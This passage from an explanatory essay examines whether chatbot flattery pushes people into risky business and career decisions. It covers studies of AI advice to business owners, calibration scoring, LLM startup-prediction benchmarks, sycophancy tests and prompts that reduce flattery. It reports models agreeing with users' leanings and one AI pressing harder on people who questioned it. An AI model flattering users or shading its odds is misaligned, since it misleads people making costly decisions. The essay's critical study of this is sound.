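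Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot's advice can change how people run real businesses and probably how much they earn. It also suggests that people who are least able to judge the advice are most at risk. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some existing knowledge to make good use of AI advice. They may also need it to judge praise. An owner who can tell that "lower your prices" doesn't suit her shop can probably also tell when a compliment is generic. The experiment didn't test this, and models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

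### More new businesses

AI now seems to be leading more people to start businesses. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, ranked American industries by how much of their work consists of tasks that people bring to Claude. Software ranks high, and mining and delivery rank low. After generative AI tools became widely available in late 2022, the number of new firms rose over 20% more in industries above the median than in those below it.

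The size of the gap depends on the data. The 20% figure comes from a commercial database of individual firms in narrowly defined industries. In the Census Bureau's monthly count of business applications, which distinguishes only about 20 broad sectors, the gap was 3.8%. Both sources show a gap in the same direction, but the smaller figure is a reason not to treat 20% as the effect of AI on American business as a whole.

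Bena and colleagues give two explanations. AI makes new products possible, and about 43% of the startups they could classify from 2023 or later sold something that depended on generative AI. AI also makes starting a company cheaper, because founders can use it for coding, marketing and customer support. Founders don't appear to have been desperate for work. Their previous employers had been growing, and they earned about as much as founders in less exposed industries. The new firms were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7% in the exposed industries.

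They don't include encouragement from chatbots among their explanations, and their method would probably miss most of its effect. They compared industries with each other, and a chatbot can flatter someone planning a café as easily as someone planning a software company. If flattery increased entry by the same amount in every industry, the gap would not change, so the 20% figure is little evidence about flattery in either direction.

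It also doesn't show that founders are making worse decisions. Suppose AI does enough of the cook's marketing and paperwork that a failed café would cost her $30,000 instead of $80,000. She then needs a 13% chance of success to break even, down from 28.6%. Her plan still has a 20% chance, but it is now worth trying, with an average gain of $16,000. If many cooks like her open cafés, four in five will fail and the closure rate may rise, even though they all decided sensibly. To find out whether decisions to start businesses had got worse, researchers would need to know how much founders lost when they failed and what they would have earned in a job.

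The types of people starting these businesses add to the concern. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) used registration records for 12.8 million new firms in China and found that registrations rose after ChatGPT's release in areas with more AI expertise. Small firms and first-time entrepreneurs accounted for the whole increase, and the new firms had fewer shareholders and smaller executive teams. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) found that AI made it easier for people to try novel ideas alone, while teams kept an advantage in product quality.

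Unlike a chatbot, a co-founder who is about to put in her own savings has a strong reason to object to a bad plan. If AI leads people to start businesses without partners, it could remove this source of criticism even if its own answers were perfectly candid. But a solo founder doesn't put a partner's savings at risk, and some of these people would never have found a partner.

### How good is the evidence that AI makes founders overconfident?

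In their review, Lu and colleagues argue that AI can make founders overconfident in several ways. It can improve a founder's work without improving her ability to judge it, so she may credit herself for what the software contributed. Sycophantic answers may inflate her confidence further. Her beliefs can also lead her to ask one-sided questions, and the answers can strengthen those beliefs and start the cycle again.

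Each part of this is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from people who weren't founders. The review relies on Cheng and colleagues' experiments for the effect of sycophancy on confidence, and those experiments were about quarrels. It also cites surveys in which entrepreneurs who used AI were more confident that they could start a business. That confidence could be justified if AI does help them, or confident people may be quicker to try new tools.

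The review's only evidence from founders that AI reinforces their existing beliefs comes from a study of one startup. In *Artificial intelligence and new venture creation*, D'Angelo, Cavallo and colleagues (2026) followed the startup, which was building a tool to help job seekers write CVs and LinkedIn posts. They conducted 16 interviews with its two founders and four outside advisers.

Lu and colleagues report that the AI's responses reinforced the founders' assumptions. The interview evidence is more tentative. One founder saw a "risk" of steering the AI towards existing beliefs, and said those beliefs were hard to spot. One adviser recalled that an entrepreneur in the company had brought biases into conversations with simulated customers, and thought the exercise would have been harder to do properly without an outsider. D'Angelo and colleagues didn't measure anyone's confidence or compare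 the founders with others who worked without AI.

The founders also responded to the problem by setting up a second AI agent to question the simulated customers, using standard rules for neutral interviews. This probably removed some leading questions, but the answers still came from a model rather than from people deciding whether to pay. The team also had paid advisers, whereas the payroll clerk would have to notice the problem herself. The case suggests that founders can fall into this loop and that some can see it happening. It can't show how often either occurs, or whether founders who miss it lose money.

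### Extreme cases and ordinary ones

The Guardian reported that Dennis Biesma, a chatbot user, put about €100,000 into a venture during a delusional episode. His case shows that someone can go from conversations with AI to a large, ruinous investment.

A single news story can't show how common this is, because journalists look for the worst outcomes and readers never hear about the people who closed the chat and went back to work. It also can't establish what the chatbot caused. The chatbot might have started the man's delusion, strengthened one that had already begun, or only supplied its subject. To tell which, we would need to know how he would have fared without it.

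His case is also a poor model for the clerk's. An overoptimistic founder usually still responds to evidence, even if too slowly. If only three groomers sign up, she will probably lower her forecast. A person in a delusional episode may explain away the same result, and he needs medical help more than a better estimate of his odds.

Documented cases of ordinary career decisions are much harder to find. Suppose a chatbot encourages a warehouse manager to resign, his search takes five months instead of the two he expected, and he accepts a job that pays slightly less. He has lost thousands of dollars, but he may blame bad luck in the job market. He may also have been about to resign anyway, and he probably didn't write down how sure he was before he asked the chatbot.

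These smaller losses could add up to more than the extreme ones. If flattery led 10,000 people to leave jobs paying $50,000 a year one month too early, together they would lose about $42 million in wages, several hundred times what Biesma put into his venture. Nobody knows whether the real number of people is close to zero, 10,000 or 100,000. Levitt's coin tosses also suggest that some people gain from a push to leave, and their gains would have to be subtracted from the losses.

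## What would calibrated AI advice look like?

A useful adviser needs calibration, so that about 20% of the plans it gives a 20% chance of success do succeed, and discrimination, so that better plans get higher odds. A chatbot that discouraged every founder would prevent many of the losses that flattery may cause, but its criticism would be as uninformative as constant praise.

### Scoring an adviser's odds

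The Brier score measures both qualities together. Each outcome counts as 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose ten people ask for advice and two of their plans succeed. If an adviser gives every plan a 90% chance of success, the squared gap is 0.01 for each success and 0.81 for each failure. The average across all ten plans is 0.65, which is the adviser's score. The table compares this adviser with four others who judge the same plans.

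| Adviser's odds | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every plan | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0% for every plan | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 20% for every plan | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% for three plans, including both successes, and 5% for the rest | 0.07 | 0.003 | 0.093 |
| 95% for the same three plans and 70% for the rest | 0.43 | 0.367 | 0.093 |

The last two columns split the Brier score in a standard way, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to AI models' ratings of their own answers. Plans given the same odds form a group. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's odds and its success rate. Resolution, which measures discrimination, is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate of 20%. The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus 0.16, which depends only on the overall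 success rate and so is the same for every adviser.

Rejecting every plan scores better than praising every plan only because most of these plans fail. Neither approach helps a founder learn whether hers is one of the two good ones. Giving every plan a 20% chance of success doesn't help her either, even though that estimate is perfectly calibrated.

The adviser in the last row has the opposite problem, with good discrimination but poor calibration. A founder who knew its record could still use it, because every plan it rated at 70% failed. AI models can behave like this. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of solving 87 mathematical conjectures with its results. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), and its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by saying 50% every time. Its estimates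 were still informative, because it solved three of the 61 problems it rated below 70% and three of the eight it rated between 80% and 89%.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) explains that a forecaster can expect the best score by stating what it believes. An adviser that believes a plan has a 20% chance of success expects a score of 0.16 if it says so. It expects worse scores if it says 50% to be kind (0.25) or 5% to sound tough (0.18). Training a model on Brier scores instead of users' ratings would therefore reward neither flattery nor feigned toughness. But the developer would need to know how the plans turned out, which can take years.

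### A reply about a café

Suppose the cook tells a chatbot that she is about to leave her job to open a café. She has run a kitchen for six years, and she has found a site where another café closed last year. An affirming reply might praise her courage and say that her experience gives her a real edge. A dismissive one might say that most cafés fail and that she should keep her job. Both replies would probably be the same if the site were much better or much worse. A calibrated reply might read:

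> About half of new American businesses are still open after five years. I don't have a reliable figure for how many cafés also pay their owner as well as a job would, but it must be lower, so I'd start at roughly 25%. Your kitchen experience raises that a little, but the café that closed on the same site probably lowers it by more. My estimate is 20%, and anything from 10% to 30% would be reasonable. You expect to gain $200,000 if the café works and lose $80,000 if it doesn't, so you need about a 29% chance of success to break even. I wouldn't resign yet. I'd want to know why the last café closed and how many customers a day you need to cover the rent. You could also run a market stall on your days off for a month, with a sales target set in advance. If you do open, I'd first work out how much you can lose without falling behind on your rent at home. I'd close if you reached that limit,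 or if the café wasn't covering its costs after nine months. Money may not be your main reason for doing this, though. How much income would you give up to run your own place?

The reply makes clear that the 25% is a guess, so she can replace it with a better figure. This matters because numbers can make weak advice look rigorous. Lu and colleagues warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which founders trust an AI's assessment because it is structured, detailed and confident. They cite a study of problem-solving in which participants accepted more than half of the AI's incorrect answers. A reply that gave her chance as 21.4% would also make a guess look rigorous.

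She could learn much more from the stall than from further discussion. If her odds of reaching the sales target are the same as in the earlier example, reaching it would raise her estimate from 20% to 50% and missing it would lower her estimate to 11%, so either result would give her a clear reason to open or not.

A stopping rule can also change the answer. If it limits her loss to $40,000, she needs only a 17% chance of success to break even, so a 20% chance becomes worth taking, with an average gain of $8,000. But some good cafés start slowly, and the rule could close hers too early. If that risk lowered her chance of success to 16%, she would lose $1,600 on average.

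The reply's last question is needed because the odds alone can't settle the decision. With a 20% chance and no stopping rule, opening the café would cost her $24,000 on average. If running her own café is worth more than that to her, and her household can survive the likely loss, she could reasonably open it anyway. The chatbot can't determine what independence is worth to her, so it should ask.

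### Can AI models supply the odds?

A model can only give a reply like this if it can estimate the odds. Early research tested whether models agree with investors. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 score 138 business plans from a startup competition using the judges' criteria. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with the judges' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

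By a similar measure, agreement between individual judges was only 0.25. This doesn't show that the model was a better judge, because averaging several people's scores cancels out some of their quirks and makes the average easier to match than one person's opinion. The judges could also have been wrong about which plans would succeed.

Experts often disagree about business ideas. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3,000 expert scores for roughly 300 product ideas. The experts used the same detailed criteria, but their agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. They agreed more about which ideas belonged in the better half. The cook learns very little if a chatbot or an investor tells her that her café is "a seven out of ten". She would probably learn more by asking which of two sites is better.

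#### Picking successful founders

Testing whether models can predict success requires comparing their forecasts with what happened. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the anonymized career histories of 9,000 startup founders, 9% of whom had succeeded. The table shows three of the models. Its first and last columns of figures are calculated from the paper's published accuracy scores.

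| Model | Share of founders it picked | Share of its picks who succeeded | Share of successful founders it missed | Likelihood ratio of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 54% | 96% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% | 84% | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 13% | 31% | 1.5 |

A pick by GPT-5 was strong evidence that a founder would succeed, but a rejection lowered the estimated chance of success only from 9% to 8.7%, because GPT-5 rejected nearly everyone. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked far more founders, so its approval was weak evidence. A founder could be rejected by GPT-5 and approved by Gemini and learn almost nothing from either verdict.

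Even GPT-5's picks would usually fail in practice. The dataset contained a far higher share of successes than the real world, where Chen and colleagues put the rate at 1.9%. At that rate, and with the same likelihood ratio, fewer than one in five of its picks would succeed. These models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better.

Telling a model the base rate may improve its calibration without making it much better at telling likely successes from likely failures. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) studied launches on Product Hunt. Within 18 months, only 0.78% had led to a Series A, usually a startup's first large venture capital investment. The researchers told three Gemini models this figure and gave them 11 anonymous facts about each launch, such as its number of upvotes. The models' average forecasts were between 0.5% and 1.3%, close to the true rate.

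The models were worse than a simple statistical formula at ranking the launches. If you picked one launch that led to funding and one that didn't, the models would give the funded one better odds 70% to 73% of the time, and the formula would do so 83% of the time. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to tens of thousands of past launches and gave it more facts about each one. But most founders who ask a chatbot for advice are relying on a model that nobody has fitted to cases like theirs.

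Models did better when they could read full descriptions and compare projects in pairs. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested them on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. Nobody knew the results yet, so the models couldn't have remembered them. Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered 79% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 60% for the best human forecaster. The human forecasters included three investors with business degrees and a panel of 346 managers. Model accuracy was slightly lower in a second set of 26 projects, and some well-known models did poorly in the first set.

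This is impressive, but it only tests ranking. If the cook has two sites in mind, a model like this might help her pick the better one, but it wouldn't show whether either gives her the 29% chance she needs.

A good list of pros and cons doesn't guarantee that a chatbot's estimate of a founder's chances is accurate. In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes arguments for and against investing in a startup, criticises them and keeps the best. They tested its final version on 130 startups, about 25% of which went on to raise more money. The system scored 0.24 for ranking them, while a random ranking would be expected to score about 0.25. The researchers conclude that the system matched the precision of human investors, but the investors had backed only six startups in the whole dataset, so the comparison is very uncertain.

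#### Why funding is not success

Most of these tests count raising money as success, because funding rounds are public and happen fairly quickly. But a startup that raises $15 million and goes bankrupt two years later would count as a success in the Product Hunt data. Success in VCBench requires a sale, stock-market listing or fundraising of more than $500 million, so a café that gave its owner a good living for 30 years would count as a failure.

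Investors and founders also need different things from a forecast. A venture capitalist with 100 startups can do well if 95 fail and one becomes enormous, but a founder has only one startup.

Kleinert and Urbig (2026) compared models' evaluations of 171 pitches by new ventures with the ventures' fundraising and survival. The evaluations matched fundraising results well. They also seemed to predict survival, but largely because the models' training data included information about some of the ventures. It would include no such information about a new café, and there is little evidence that models have any special skill at predicting whether the café will last and support the cook, which is what matters most to her.

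#### Forecasting in general

AI forecasters have become very good at questions about public events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test.

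The bots in Wilson's comparison were the best of 274, and a team of all 274 did much worse. An ordinary chatbot may also do worse if it answers from memory. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models only the text of 3,000 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better). Using the base rate as the forecast for every question would have scored only 0.024 to 0.033 worse.

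So the cook's chatbot may forecast well but lack the facts it needs. A forecaster can look up how many cars a company sold last quarter, but not how many people walk past the cook's site on a rainy Tuesday. If she counts them and gives the chatbot the number, its estimate may improve more than it would with a better model.

#### A second check that can only lower the score

An adviser might correct for founders' optimism by making a second, sceptical assessment. *DealsFlow* (Tang, Carson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a UK investment fund uses to assess startups. A model scores each startup's pitch in six categories. The system then caps scores for claims with no outside evidence, and the model checks the pitch again for contradictions and implausible claims. This second check can lower a score by up to 20 points but cannot raise it.

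The researchers tested the system on 142 of the fund's older investments, 43 of which had become worthless. Given a random pair of one worthless and one surviving investment, the full system scored the survivor higher 71% of the time, up from 68% without the cap and the second check. The second check accounted for most of the gain. Used alone, it lowered the average score by about four points for the worthless investments but only about one point for those that more than doubled in value. This uneven reduction improved the ranking, whereas taking three points off every startup would have left it unchanged.

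The test can't show whether the lower-only rule helped, because the researchers didn't compare it with a second check that could also raise scores. The model may also have known how some of the investments turned out, and its web searches weren't limited to information from before the fund invested. A lower-only rule makes sense for pitches, which are nearly always exaggerated, but it could harm a person asking about her own plan. If she underrates herself, she may need a second check that raises the estimate.

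### Testing an adviser

A user can check for sycophancy even if she doesn't know whether her plan is good. She could present the plan once as her own and once as a rival's, keeping the facts about the founder's experience and savings the same. If the chatbot gives her café a 45% chance of success but gives the rival's 15%, something other than the facts is affecting its estimate. The word "rival" might also suggest that she wants a low number, so she could try a version about a stranger. Because answers vary randomly, it helps to repeat each version a few times, in new conversations with memory turned off.

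She could also express opposite leanings. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, turned this test into a score. They gave six models questions with no agreed answer, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a hint that the user leaned one way or the other. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

S = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes ÷ share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards no)

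If a model says yes 80% of the time to users who lean towards yes and 40% of the time to users who lean towards no, S is 0.3. A model whose answers don't depend on the user's leaning scores zero. On Reddit disputes about who was in the wrong, the average score ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. Those scores correspond to giving an answer about 1.3 times and 3.3 times as often when the user leaned towards it. Models generally agreed more with users who sounded more certain, which is bad for overconfident founders.

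Another test is to push back without adding any evidence. If the cook only says that the chatbot is being negative, its estimate should stay at 20%. If she says that the last café closed because its owner retired, the estimate should rise. A model can also fail this test by arguing harder. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which an AI tried harder to persuade professionals the more they questioned its answers. Repeating the estimate and saying what evidence would change it would be more useful.

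However, a model that gave everyone a 50% chance of success would pass all three tests. To find out whether a model's odds are right, somebody has to record them and check what happened in many cases. If a model gives 50 cafés a 20% chance each, about ten should succeed, but luck alone could easily produce anything from five to 15. Fifty cases are therefore enough to show that the odds are wrong if such cafés really succeed half the time, but not if they succeed 25% of the time.

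A single founder can't collect 50 outcomes, but an AI company could ask users for permission to contact them a year later. The results would still be incomplete, because people whose cafés had failed might be less willing to reply, and people who followed discouraging advice would have no café to report on. Tang and colleagues had a similar problem, because they knew the outcomes of only the startups that the fund had backed.

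### Prompts that may help

Bhalla and Gligorić found that telling a chatbot not to be sycophantic was unreliable. The instruction reduced sycophancy somewhat in some models and increased it in others, and it helped least when users sounded most certain.

A more detailed prompt worked much better. It included ten worked examples in which the model identified the answer the user was hinting at, considered what it would say if the user had hinted at the opposite, and reasoned from general knowledge before answering. This reduced sycophancy to nearly zero in most of the models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the score with users who sounded certain fell from 1.40 to 0.02. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already tended to disagree with users, became more contrary. The test used only yes-or-no questions, so the prompt may work less well for a long discussion of a business plan.

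In the same experiments, models were most sycophantic when users phrased their leaning as a command, and often much less so when they phrased it as a question. The cook should therefore probably ask "How likely is this café to succeed?" instead of saying that it will succeed and asking for help with the launch.

The table lists other suggested prompts. Nobody has tested these exact wordings on people who then made business or career decisions, so the evidence for them is indirect.

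| Prompt | Evidence for it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| "What usually happens to businesses like this? Start there, then adjust for my details." | Comparable cases can help a model predict startup success | The chatbot may invent or misremember the figures |
| "What would you say if I were hoping for the opposite answer?" | Considering the opposite reduced sycophancy on debate questions | The tested prompt also included ten worked examples |
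| "Which of these two plans is stronger, and why?" | Some models ranked Kickstarter projects better than people did | Both plans may be bad |
| "What result would show that I'm wrong, and what is the cheapest way to get it?" | Founders who learned to test their ideas were more likely to drop them | Human instructors taught the founders |

*Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel, 2026) provides the evidence for using comparable cases. Its method shows a model a set of similar startups before the model makes a prediction. The cook could do something similar by finding out what happened to the last ten cafés that opened in her town and giving that list to the chatbot. This would also reduce the risk that the chatbot invents figures.

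AI may be most useful for the last prompt in the table. Lu and colleagues cite a study of nine startups that found AI can make experiments cheaper and shorten the time from idea to test. In an afternoon, a chatbot could design the cook's stall menu, calculate the sales she needs and write a short survey. The evidence would then come from customers' decisions, so a flattering chatbot would have less influence over the result.

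### Should encouragement depend on the user?

The MIT team that separated numerical from verbal sycophancy is studying whether some people need more of it than others. As LaMontagne reports, Zuo suggests that an AI could be more encouraging with new employees who lack confidence and more direct with experienced managers. The team is randomly varying both kinds of sycophancy to see how they affect people's decisions, but it has not yet reported results.

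Adjusting the tone is sensible, because a kinder reply can still include the same estimate. Adjusting the numbers is much harder to defend, and could leave an underconfident person too pessimistic. Suppose a founder thinks her chance of success is 20% when it is really 30%. A sycophantic model might tell her 22%, while an accurate one would tell her 30%, which is more encouraging.

It is also hard to tell who needs encouragement. People who sound unsure may be right to be unsure, and the poorly prepared owners in the 1985 survey were as confident as the well-prepared ones. Experience in one field can also mislead, since a senior banker who wants to open a café may write with authority but know less about cafés than a nervous waiter.

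An AI that decides how much hope a user should have also undermines her autonomy, because it makes part of her decision for her, and she may never find out. If it hides poor odds to keep her motivated, she can't choose to accept them. It would be better to let users set the tone, as some companies already do, and to keep the estimate the same whatever tone they choose.

Respect for users' autonomy also limits how much criticism a chatbot should volunteer. A woman who has already opened her café and asks for help with a sign doesn't need to hear how many cafés fail. She may know the odds and have decided the attempt is worth it. But if she mentions she is about to borrow against her house for a second site, one sentence about the risk would be justified, because the loan would be hard to undo and she may not have considered how she would repay it.

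Another objection is that the chatbot has only the cook's account. She may leave out the popular café across the street because she thinks her coffee is better, or forget to mention that 40 office workers have already asked her to cater their lunches. A model that confidently contradicts her has no more information than one that flatters her. But a model can make its estimate conditional on facts it doesn't have. For example, it might give her a 25% chance if the last café closed because its owner retired, and 10% if it closed because too few people walked past.

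The same approach works for career advice. When a worker says his manager is impossible and asks whether to resign, a chatbot that has heard only his side can't tell who is being unreasonable. It can still help with what matters whoever is to blame, by telling him that a job search may take five months rather than the two he expects and asking whether his savings would last that long.
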